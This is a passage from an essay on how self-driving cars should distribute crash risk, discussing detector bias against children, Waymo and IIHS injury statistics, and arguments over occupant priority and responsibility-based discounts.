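| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
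| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily treat people more equally. Cascade R-CNN misses far fewer people than PRNet, but it misses children about five times as often as adults, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. Miss rates rise for everyone at night, to an average of 63 percent for children and 38 percent for adults, although the figure for children is uncertain because the main night-time dataset contains only 68 of them. The detectors miss about 17 percent of both women and men by day, but 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men at night.

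Li and colleagues suspect that detectors miss children because children are small. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. Suppose a detector recognises a 1.7-metre adult at 60 metres. A 1.1-metre child looks as tall only at about 39 metres. At 54 km/h, the car takes 1.4 seconds to cover those 21 metres, and it could have been braking during that time. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* examines whether gaps between groups remain when people's size in the image is held constant, and adds pose and partial occlusion as further sources of unequal miss rates.

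These miss rates don't measure how often a robotaxi overlooks a child, because Li and colleagues tested research detectors on single camera images. A robotaxi also has radar and laser sensors and gets a new image many times a second. The extra images help less than one might hope, though, because a child who is too small to recognise in one image is nearly as small in the next. I expect the gap to be much narrower in a commercial car, but not zero. Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. Geisslinger and colleagues kept age out of their cost function, but a child can still be less protected if the perception system detects her later.

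### People hit after the first collision

A planner can also leave people out because they come into danger only later. In manoeuvre B the oncoming driver may swerve onto the far pavement. In manoeuvre C the car may reach someone walking behind the hedge. Adding a risk of 3 for that walker raises C's score to 15, so the total-risk rule selects A.

The self-driving car may also come later in a chain of collisions. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car dragged her and, according to Teoh and colleagues, probably injured her further. A planner that scored the stop as safe once the first impact was over would have failed to count the pedestrian under the car.

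Crash statistics can also leave people out. If an oncoming driver swerves to avoid a Waymo car and hits a tree without touching it, Waymo excludes the crash from its comparison with human drivers, because police records don't list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. The rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it omits people who are hurt while avoiding Waymo's cars.

### Animals

An injury scale for people does not count harm to animals. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, a Waymo car carrying a passenger ran over a small unleashed dog, and incidents with animals led to local protests. Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors, urged California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether self-driving cars can operate in their communities.

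We can give animals some weight without putting people in much danger for their sake. If we replace the cyclist in the example with a dog, braking in the lane remains the best choice as long as the dog's risk counts for less than 83 percent as much as a person's. Even a tiny weight is enough to make the car brake for a dog when the road behind is clear.

### The record of one fleet

Across a whole fleet, we can count injuries instead of estimating risks. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its injury crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figures to allow for injury crashes that are not reported to the police,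 which a federal estimate puts at 32 percent.

The table compares how many injury crashes Waymo's cars had with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, whoever was at fault. The totals are Waymo's published rates multiplied by its mileage, and they include a few crash types that the table leaves out.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change | Share of all injury crashes |
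| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% → 4% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% → 5% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% → 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% → 1% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% → 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% → 48% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% → 13% |
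| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% | |

The counts for vulnerable road users are small, so the estimated reductions are uncertain. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95 percent intervals are 84 to 97 percent for pedestrians, 74 to 94 percent for cyclists and 63 to 92 percent for motorcyclists. Waymo reported nearly the same reductions from an earlier journal paper covering 56.7 million miles, with 92 percent for pedestrians and 82 percent each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

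The finding that Waymo's cars hurt far fewer pedestrians holds even without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, but the benefit in front-to-rear crashes depends a good deal on that adjustment. If we undo it by taking 32 percent off each benchmark, the reduction is still 89 percent for pedestrians and 80 percent for cyclists. But the benchmark for front-to-rear crashes falls to about 115, and the reduction there shrinks from 48 percent to 23 percent.

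Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. Human drivers in the records that Teoh and colleagues used had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would come to about six over Waymo's whole mileage.

### Do occupants gain more than other motorists?

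Waymo's data don't directly show how many of the injured people were in its own cars, because the federal reporting form records only the worst injury in each crash. A broken arm is recorded the same way whether the injured person was riding in the robotaxi or driving the car that hit it. Waymo says it chose to count everyone involved because looking only at its own occupants could miss harm to people outside.

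We can still get some idea from the kinds of crash. Pedestrians and two-wheelers have their own categories, so the people hurt in single-vehicle crashes are nearly all occupants, and those crashes have almost disappeared. Airbag data also help, because Waymo publishes separate rates for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off and crashes in which its own car's did. Multiplying these rates by the mileage in the four areas that have both gives the following numbers.

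| Airbag crashes in four areas | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airbag in the car itself | 286 | 13 | −95% |
| Airbags only in other vehicles | 126 | 65 | −48% |
| Total | 412 | 78 | −81% |

Crashes violent enough to set off an airbag have become rarer for both groups, but the fall is about twice as large for the robotaxi. Crashes with airbags going off only in other vehicles have risen from 31 percent of the total to 83 percent. This doesn't prove that Waymo's software favours its occupants, because in a rear-end crash it is usually the striking car's front airbags that go off, and robotaxis are rarely the striking car. Jang estimates that in fairly severe front-to-rear crashes, self-driving cars struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is 1 by definition, since every such crash has one striking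 and one struck vehicle.

A fleet's injury rate also depends on how often its cars are empty. In one set of 167 driverless crashes that Jang analysed, somebody was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty car and 44 percent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Jang concludes that occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. An empty robotaxi does reduce injuries per mile, because a human taxi driver would have been at risk on the same stretch of road. But a passenger deciding whether to get in wants to know the risk in an occupied car, which is higher than the average over all miles suggests.

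Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, so its airbag figures don't depend on occupancy, and that these figures have fallen about as much as injuries. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars explain the whole improvement, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

### An independent count

Waymo compiled the figures above itself, though from crash reports that the law requires and anyone can download. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places.

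Self-driving companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. On that basis, the company's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity, or none. If all seven were treated as injury crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72 percent.

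The study can't yet confirm Waymo's numbers for vulnerable road users. The ratios below divide Waymo's crash rate by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate was lower.

| | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
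| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |

The figure for cyclists rests on three crashes, too few to support much of a conclusion, although it looks alarming beside Waymo's claim of an 86 percent reduction. With one crash fewer, the ratio would have been 0.79. The two sources also measure different things. Teoh and colleagues include crashes in which nobody was hurt, and companies must report very minor contact with a cyclist that human drivers might never mention. I trust Waymo's larger count more on this point, but I'd want somebody outside the company to repeat it.

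These results cover only Waymo, because no other operator publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Jang instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and includes every company that files reports. Compared with human crashes, a much smaller share of driverless crashes involve a single vehicle (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share) or a turn across an oncoming vehicle's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). This fits Waymo's results, but most of the driverless crashes in the data are Waymo's. The mix also doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes, since a fleet that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix.

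Jang also found a reason to be careful with the companies' own descriptions. A language model was used to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the operator's framing. Jang therefore relied on the recorded points of contact to calculate the ratio of striking to struck vehicles.

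### When the total falls but one group's share rises

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes could shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users. He argues that fewer total crashes don't necessarily mean a fairer outcome.

The three-manoeuvre example shows how this can happen, though there the danger moves the other way. If a fleet that always brakes in its lane is updated to leave the road instead, total harm over a million encounters falls from 1,400 to 1,200. Harm to cyclists falls from 1,200 to zero, while harm to occupants rises from 200 to 1,200. The manufacturer could truthfully report a 14 percent improvement in safety, but the occupants would have good reason to complain.

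Waymo's record looks different so far. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 13 percent of Waymo's. Front-to-rear crashes have grown most as a share and are now nearly half the total. But the total has fallen so much that there are fewer of these crashes too, so their larger share doesn't make anyone worse off. A group is worse off if its injuries per mile have gone up, and the published figures don't show that for any of the main crash types. There could still be such a group, because neither Waymo's table nor the IIHS study separates children from adults or people in wheelchairs from other pedestrians. The detection studies suggest that children would be the first group to check.

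### Does delay cost lives?

If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, every month without them means more deaths. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) makes this case using a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across a third of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. No Waymo crashed and nobody was hurt, yet the incident made the news, while the deaths of about 115 Americans on an average day in crashes with human drivers do not. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that this double standard slows adoption and so lets people die.

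The argument doesn't require the cars to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For a rough estimate, 115 deaths a day in the United States is about 42,000 a year. Suppose early cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers and do a tenth of the driving. They would prevent about 420 deaths a year, so waiting five years for a better car would mean about 2,100 more deaths.

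That sum leaves out how early crashes could delay later cars. As Teoh and colleagues note, two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise. Suppose a scandal delays by one year the arrival of cars that are 90 percent safer and do half the driving. About 18,900 more people would die, nine times the number the early cars saved in five years. So the argument depends on whether early release makes the better cars arrive sooner, through experience on the road, or later, by destroying trust.

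The effect on injuries also depends on what the robotaxi rides replace. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, robotaxis reduce injuries as long as more than about 18 percent of their miles replace miles that people would have driven. That should be easy to achieve in a city where most people drive. But if the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the train, each robotaxi mile brings a small new risk to everyone along the route. Waymo uses the wrong test when it says that its service would have to increase overall traffic by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic.

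Hölzer doubts that today's human drivers are the right comparison. He cites a chapter by road-safety researchers who think that a driver supported by technology could, under certain conditions, be at least as safe as a fully automated car. Waymo replies that automatic emergency braking prevents only about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That comes to roughly an eighth of the total, far less than the 82 percent reduction in Waymo's own injury crashes. But emergency braking could reach millions of ordinary cars sooner, and a country could encourage it alongside self-driving cars.

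### Who is exposed, and who benefits?

A more basic objection to the early-deployment argument is that it adds up lives without regard to whose they are. Most of the people whom better cars would save live in other places and later years, while the people exposed to the early cars live in the few cities where companies test them, and many never ride in one. Hölzer adds that the service may be too expensive for poor people and unavailable in rural areas. If early cars were more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers are, cyclists in those cities would bear the added risk for other people's benefit without having been asked.

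The objection is much weaker if the cars are already safer for each group they endanger. A pedestrian in Phoenix who never rides in a robotaxi still gains when a safer car replaces a human driver on her street, and Waymo's figures suggest that she gains a great deal. I think the case for early deployment is strong for Waymo's current service in its current cities, but that case doesn't extend to other companies. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of the crashes Cruise reported from 2021 to 2024 serious enough for a police report, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. They couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because they didn't have its mileage.

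Before letting a new company's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, a regulator could demand evidence that no group will be worse off. That evidence takes a lot of driving to collect. Human drivers have only two or three police-reported crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, so even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance. Simulation and test drives with a safety driver can rule out the worst designs, but some cyclists will still share the road with the new cars before anyone knows whether those cars are safer for them.

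## May the car favour the people inside it?

In the three-manoeuvre example, a planner that counts everyone equally chooses to leave the road (C), which exposes its occupant to a risk of 12. Braking in the lane (A) would have exposed her to a risk of 2. She paid for the trip and may well ask why her own car gives her safety no more weight than anyone else's.

The designers could favour her with an occupant weight $w$, which multiplies her risk before the planner adds it to other people's. The scores become

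$$A=2w+12,\qquad B=6w+9,\qquad C=12w$$

C scores lowest up to an occupant weight of 1.2, and A scores lowest above that. B never scores lowest, because it scores lower than A only at weights below 0.75 and lower than C only at weights above 1.5. Counting the occupant as 1.25 people is therefore enough to move the danger from her to the cyclist.

### The case for priority

A passenger in a self-driving car has handed control to the software, so her safety depends wholly on it, while a cyclist can still steer or stop. We expect people who take charge of others, such as mountain guides and babysitters, to look after those people first. Florida International University's *Why Self-Driving Cars Must NOT Be Programmed to Kill*, a course text, compares the car to a lawyer, who follows her client's directions even if ignoring them would benefit other people more. On this view, a company betrays a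 passenger's trust if it lets its car drive her into a ditch for a stranger's sake.

Human drivers protect themselves too, and few people blame them. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody can reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the case to show that American law lets people break traffic rules to prevent injury.

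The philosopher Woollard offers a moral basis for such permissions in *The New Trolley Problem*. In her example, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would kill Bob. Most people think Bob may drive on. Woollard argues that nothing could truly belong to us, not even our own bodies, unless we were sometimes permitted to let harm happen to others.

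A practical argument for favouring occupants is that more people might buy the cars. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, mentions a survey in which most people said they wouldn't buy a car that might sacrifice them. If they keep driving themselves, more people will get hurt. As an invented example, suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance, equal-weight self-driving cars injure 20, and cars that favour their occupants injure 22. If equal-weight cars took over 10 percent of the driving, injuries would fall from 100 to 92. Cars that favour their occupants would achieve the same with 10.3 percent, so they would need to attract only a few more buyers to reduce total injuries further.

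### "Save the one in the car"

Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, gave another reason at the Paris motor show in 2016. Taylor (2016) reported on 5 October, in *Save the driver, says Benz*, that the company would program its future cars to save the people they carry. Von Hugo told him that a car could sacrifice itself, but that in a complex situation nobody knows what happens next to the people outside, so "you save the ones you know you can save."

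The American magazine *Car and Driver* also published the remarks, and WGBH's *Carmakers Question the Future of the Automobile, the Driver and the Industry* (2016) credits that report to the same reporter. The Drive's *Autonomous Cars Don't Have a Trolley Problem Problem* dates the remarks to 7 October and calls von Hugo the first significant figure at a carmaker to take a position on the trolley problem.

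The company soon backed away. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints a statement in which Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, said that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that no programmer or automated system has the right to judge what a person's life is worth. Daimler added that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. Mercedes told Jalopnik that the published quotation was wrong and left out some of von Hugo's words. On 20 October, Morris added the company's correction to his article.

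It's hard to see how missing words could have reversed the meaning, since Taylor's report includes von Hugo's reasoning as well as his conclusion. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* has the same words, although all these reports may come from one interview. But the quotation is narrower than the headlines, because von Hugo was talking about a case where the only certainty is that one death can be prevented. He based his preference for the occupants on that certainty and didn't mention who had bought the car.

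The argument that saving the occupant is more certain doesn't justify giving the occupant extra weight in a planner that calculates expected harm. If a swerve has a 60 percent chance of saving a pedestrian, the planner already counts only 60 percent of the benefit, so extra weight for the occupant would count the same uncertainty twice. Saving the pedestrian can also be the more certain outcome, because a pedestrian whom the car steers around is usually safe, while the occupant's injuries depend on what the car hits next.

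Daimler's statement also doesn't settle how much weight each person's risk should get. A planner that adds up those risks has to give each one a weight, and treating everyone equally means setting every weight to 1.

### Danger for people who never agreed

A passenger and a robotaxi company can't agree between themselves to put a cyclist in more danger, because she isn't a party to their contract and gets nothing from the trip. The same limit applies to guides and lawyers. A guide may use her last rope to save her own client, but she may not take a rope that another group is hanging on.

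Woollard draws this line with a second version of her example. The boulder now blocks Bob's road to the hospital, and he can clear the way only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may not do this, even though he will die otherwise. The difference is that he would be doing harm rather than merely allowing it.

In most conflicts on the road, the self-driving car is the source of the danger. The permission to protect oneself may cover a car that does not block a runaway truck heading for a group of pedestrians, but it hardly covers a car that swerves into them to save its passengers. Woollard warns that this distinction may not apply to self-driving cars in the same way, because a machine, not a person, acts at the moment of the crash. How it applies depends partly on what owners expect and on the conditions under which society allows the cars on the road.

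The law on self-protection has limits too. D'Amato and colleagues quote Florida's jury instructions, which let a driver plead necessity if she broke the law to escape an imminent danger to herself or someone else. She must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm she avoided must outweigh the harm she caused. Crossing a solid line to save her own life would qualify, but running over two people to do so would not. We may still forgive a driver who runs them over in panic. A company that writes the same choice into its software months earlier isn't acting in panic or to save its own life.

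D'Amato and colleagues, who include engineers from Ford and Stanford, propose a rule for such conflicts. The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and it may not resolve a conflict with one by breaching its duty to another. Christian Gerdes, one of the group, asks in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) why it would be acceptable to avoid a bicycle by swerving into a car whose driver was obeying the law. Hübner and White likewise argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) that minimising harm ignores the difference between people already involved in an impending crash and people who aren't.

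In the three-manoeuvre example, this rule excludes B, which puts a risk of 8 on the two people in the oncoming car. It doesn't clearly decide between A and C, where the occupant's interests conflict with the cyclist's. Gerdes wants the car to use its full physical capabilities to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else, which favours C. But he also calls it "unpalatable" for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save more people.

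### Berkey on richer and poorer road users

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that occupant priority is unfair. He expects self-driving cars to be luxury goods at first, while poorer people keep driving ordinary cars. If self-driving cars favour their occupants whenever a crash is likely, they will shift risk from richer road users to poorer ones.

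He illustrates this with the Cliffside Road case. A bus with a human driver and 30 passengers swerves into the inner lane of a narrow road to avoid an animal. A self-driving car with one occupant comes round a bend towards it. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver is virtually certain to swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of losing control and sending everyone on the bus over the cliff. That makes 27.9 expected deaths (0.9 × 31). If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying and, if she survives, a 50 percent chance of serious injury. The bus then has about a 99 percent chance of continuing safely. Even if the remaining 1 percent meant death for everyone on board, the expected deaths would be 0.41 (0.1 + 0.01 × 31).

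In his other case, Country Road, a small car with two people in it has stopped across the lane of a self-driving SUV. A truck is approaching in the opposite lane.

| The SUV's options | Its occupant | People outside | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in lane | Probably a minor injury | Passenger almost certainly dies, driver probably injured | about 1 |
| Hit a concrete wall | 30% serious injury, 2% death | Unhurt | 0.02 |
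| Cross to the far shoulder | 10% minor injury | 70% chance that the truck hits the small car, then 90% that both people in it die | 1.26 |

A planner designed to protect only the SUV's occupant would cross to the far shoulder, even though that is the deadliest option overall. The SUV would probably reach the shoulder without touching anyone, in which case crash statistics such as Waymo's would omit the SUV.

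Berkey instead proposes a principle he calls Fair Risk Distribution. Designers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, and it takes priority over equality. He argues that the two aims rarely conflict, because people don't know in advance where they will be in a crash. Someone who always drives the same road in the same direction may be an exception.

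He considers the reply that people who switch to a safer car reduce everyone's risk and so deserve a larger share of the benefit. He would accept this if everybody could afford to switch, because those who still drove themselves for pleasure would then be choosing to endanger others. But while the safer cars remain expensive, their occupants can't claim a reward for something other people are too poor to do.

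This makes the argument depend on prices. A writer for the Prindle Institute, which works on ethics education, similarly worried that Mercedes buyers would get priority over everyone else "by writing a check". If robotaxi rides become cheaper than running an old car, the wealth gap could close or even reverse. Berkey expects rides to cost more than owning an ordinary car for some time, but he admits that the inequality would be smaller if the most optimistic forecasts came true. His case for pedestrians and cyclists is less dependent on prices. He suggests that they should bear less risk than people in vehicles because they create less danger for others. (The next section takes up whether creating a danger should reduce a person's claim to protection.)

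A carmaker might object that companies already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but endanger those in smaller cars. Berkey replies that we should find this troubling too. He suspects people overlook that vehicles differ from most products, which can be made safer for the buyer without harming anyone else.

A better objection is that self-driving cars may be so safe that everyone gains even if the cars favour their occupants. Berkey agrees that we should accept such cars if the only alternative were today's roads. But he thinks companies could explain to buyers how much safer a car that gives everyone equal weight would be for them than driving. Waymo's figures support him. They show 95 percent fewer crashes that set off the car's own airbag than with human drivers, and the reduction would still be 90 percent if equal weighting doubled the rate of those crashes. A buyer who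 cares only about herself should therefore prefer an equal-weight car to driving, though she would still prefer one that favoured her.

### May a company follow its competitors?

Berkey argues that no firm may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, however, he thinks the others are probably free to follow. Most buyers would choose the car that favours them, so a firm that held back would lose sales without making anyone safer. He calls this a collective action problem and would ideally have the law forbid such cars.

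The second half of Berkey's claim is too generous to the followers. He assumes that a firm would lose all its customers if it held back, but many people choose a car for its price or comfort and can't see the weights in its cost function. If a firm sells 100,000 cars a year and would lose 20,000 of those sales by keeping equal weights, the other 80,000 cars would still put less risk on people outside. His conclusion holds only for a market in which buyers know the weights and care about little else.

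### How much priority?

One way to favour occupants is to give them absolute priority. The planner compares its options by the occupants' risk first and considers other people's risk only to break a tie. Exact ties almost never occur when risks are decimals, so other people's risk would hardly ever matter. For example, an SUV's occupant barely feels a collision with a pedestrian but could be badly hurt if a truck hit her from behind. The planner might therefore not brake for a pedestrian when a truck was following closely.

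A modest occupant weight changes only close decisions. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* gives an example of a close decision, in which a simulated car with two occupants is travelling at 12 m/s. The predicted injuries give a cost of 0.95 for hitting one pedestrian and 1.81 for hitting a rigid barrier. With equal weights, the car hits a single pedestrian, but it hits the barrier instead if there are two. The table compares this case with the others, on the assumption that a second pedestrian doubles the cost to 1.90. For Berkey's cases, it includes only deaths.

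| Case | Choice with equal weights | Weight above which it changes | New choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two occupants, two pedestrians | Hit the barrier | 1.05 | Hit the pedestrians |
| Three manoeuvres | Leave the road | 1.2 | Brake in lane |
| Lane position between truck and cyclist | Move towards the truck | 1.25 | Stay in the centre |
| Country Road | Hit the wall | about 50 | Stay in lane |
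| Cliffside Road | Hit the wall | 279 | Stay in lane |

If we also count serious injuries, each as the fraction of a death that the US Department of Transportation assigns, the last two figures fall to roughly 25 and 190. Berkey's cases are thus strong evidence against absolute priority but provide little evidence about a weight of 1.5. The lane example is the best reason to worry about a modest weight, because a fleet makes that choice so often.

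Most people are occupants on some trips and pedestrians or cyclists on others, which weakens the case for giving occupants a weight above 1. Someone who is the occupant in half of the three-manoeuvre encounters and the cyclist in the other half has an average risk of 6 if the car always chooses C, and 7 if it always chooses A. She benefits from A only if she is the occupant more than about 55 percent of the time. Giving occupants extra weight therefore helps people who mostly travel by car and increases the risk to those who mostly walk or cycle.

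Using the occupants' safety to break a near-tie does little harm. Giving them more weight than that is justified only if there is evidence that buyers would otherwise keep driving themselves, and only as far as needed to persuade them to switch. Even weighting occupants and pedestrians equally may favour occupants too much. Berkey suggests that it may be wrong to swerve into a single pedestrian even to protect several occupants. In the simulation, the car would avoid the pedestrian only if the occupant weight were below about 0.53, or about half that with four occupants. So no fixed weight can express Berkey's view, and the designers would need a separate rule against steering into people.

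### Does it matter who is inside?

A private owner might seem to have the strongest claim, because the car is hers. But owning the car doesn't give her a right to endanger others with it. She also had more choice than a robotaxi passenger about which car to use and how often. If she knowingly buys one that favours her, she bears some responsibility for the danger it moves onto other people. (Whether owners may choose the setting themselves is a question for a later section.)

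A robotaxi passenger relies on the company more completely, since she knows nothing about the car's software or maintenance. This reliance gives her a strong claim to careful operation, sound brakes and an honest account of the risks, but it doesn't entitle her to more protection than the cyclist, who has no say in the software either.

A child in the back seat didn't choose the trip, so Berkey's reason for giving vehicle occupants more of the risk doesn't apply to her. A reader commenting on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog argues that it would be unfair for a child to die just because she was in the car and not on the road. But a child on the road is just as innocent, so the child passenger has a good claim to a weight of 1, but not to more. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan report that even adults who imagined their own child in the car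 favoured saving the greater number.

An empty car has nobody inside to favour, so the obvious principle is the one Dirk Wisselmann, who was responsible for ethical issues at BMW, states in Gulf Times' *Are we safer when the computer does the driving*: "material damage rather than personal injury". University of San Francisco's *Driverless Cars Case Study* (2024) records that the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had no passengers inside when rescuers arrived. Stopping at once and staying there would have endangered nobody inside.

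Still, an empty car shouldn't always wreck itself to protect others. Driving into the ditch could kill someone walking behind the hedge, and a wreck that rolls back onto the road endangers the next driver. Nor should the car wreck itself to spare a cyclist a one-in-a-billion risk of death, as it would have to if property counted for nothing. But if a death counts as $9.4 million, a $100,000 car should wreck itself only to prevent a risk above about 1 percent, and that threshold is far too high. A limit on acceptable risk, like the one Geisslinger and colleagues use, would avoid both problems. The car would have to wreck itself if every other option exceeded the limit, but not to reduce a risk already below it.

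An empty car can usually protect people in less drastic ways. A slow trip or hard braking bothers nobody inside, so the planner can drop its penalties for the occupants' delay and discomfort. The car can then give cyclists more room on every pass, as long as it takes account of the drivers behind. But designers should make the car assume that somebody is inside unless its sensors clearly show otherwise, because a child asleep across the back seat may not trigger the seat-belt sensor.

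## Should harm to some people weigh less because of what they did or who they are?

In the three-manoeuvre example, the cyclist swerves into the middle of the lane and the planner drives the car into a ditch to spare her. The occupant might accept that her own safety counts for no more than a stranger's, and still object that the stranger caused the trouble. A responsibility discount would answer her objection by reducing the weight of a person's risk because that person created the danger. With a discount of $d$ for the cyclist, the scores become

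$$A=2+12(1-d),\qquad B=14+(1-d),\qquad C=12$$

C scores lowest up to a discount of one sixth, and A scores lowest above that. Counting the cyclist as four fifths of a person is enough to move the danger back to her. An occupant weight above 1.2 had the same effect, because the choice between A and C depends only on the ratio of the two weights. The occupant of a car that obeys every traffic rule would rarely get a discount, while pedestrians and cyclists often break rules. A manufacturer could therefore favour its customers without setting an occupant weight.

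### Who created the danger?

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people responsible for a danger should by default bear more of its risk. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Minimising harm would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the truck would not have had to hit anybody if the students had looked.

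He contrasts the students, who took a gamble, with three marathon runners whom a misleading sign sends off the closed course and in front of a car. The runners had every reason to believe that the road was free of traffic, so they are in danger through bad luck and are no more responsible than the man walking nearby. The driver should therefore steer towards the one man to spare the three.

Kauppinen holds that someone is responsible for a dangerous situation if she was in a position to know that her action might create one, could have done something else without undue burden, and acted voluntarily. She then loses her right not to have the risk shifted onto her. He takes this idea from theories of self-defence and supports it by arguing that it is unfair for an innocent third party to bear the consequences of someone else's choices. Santoni de Sio (2017) likewise includes responsibility among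 the legal constraints on lethal force.

A fixed discount can't reproduce Kauppinen's verdict about the students. If all four people face the same risk, the truck spares Sven only when the three students' combined weight, $3(1-d)$, is less than 1, so the discount has to exceed two thirds. With ten students it has to exceed 90 percent. Discounts that large have troubling results in other cases. On the US Department of Transportation's scale, a critical injury counts as more than half a death, so a planner that gave a careless student a weight of one third would kill him to spare a bystander such an injury. Kauppinen avoids fixed numbers by putting responsibility ahead of minimising harm. He treats this as a presumption that a looming catastrophe could override, but he doesn't say how many students' deaths would count as a catastrophe.

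### People who choose to travel by car

Kauppinen applies the same principle to the car's occupant. In another of his cases, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but he chose a trip that he knew might endanger somebody. Kauppinen concludes that a programmer, who owes neither of them any special loyalty, should put the larger share of the risk on Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery with perhaps a four-fifths chance that the car risks Jerry's life and a one-fifth chance that it risks Janey's.

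In the three-manoeuvre example, choosing C four times out of five and A once gives the occupant an average risk of 10 and the cyclist 2.4. The total is 12.4, only slightly more than the 12 from always choosing C.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes did nothing different from other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that this shows the user isn't to blame, but not that an innocent sunbather should suffer instead. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, similarly suggests that whoever brings a self-driving car onto public roads may have to bear most of any harm, at least in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

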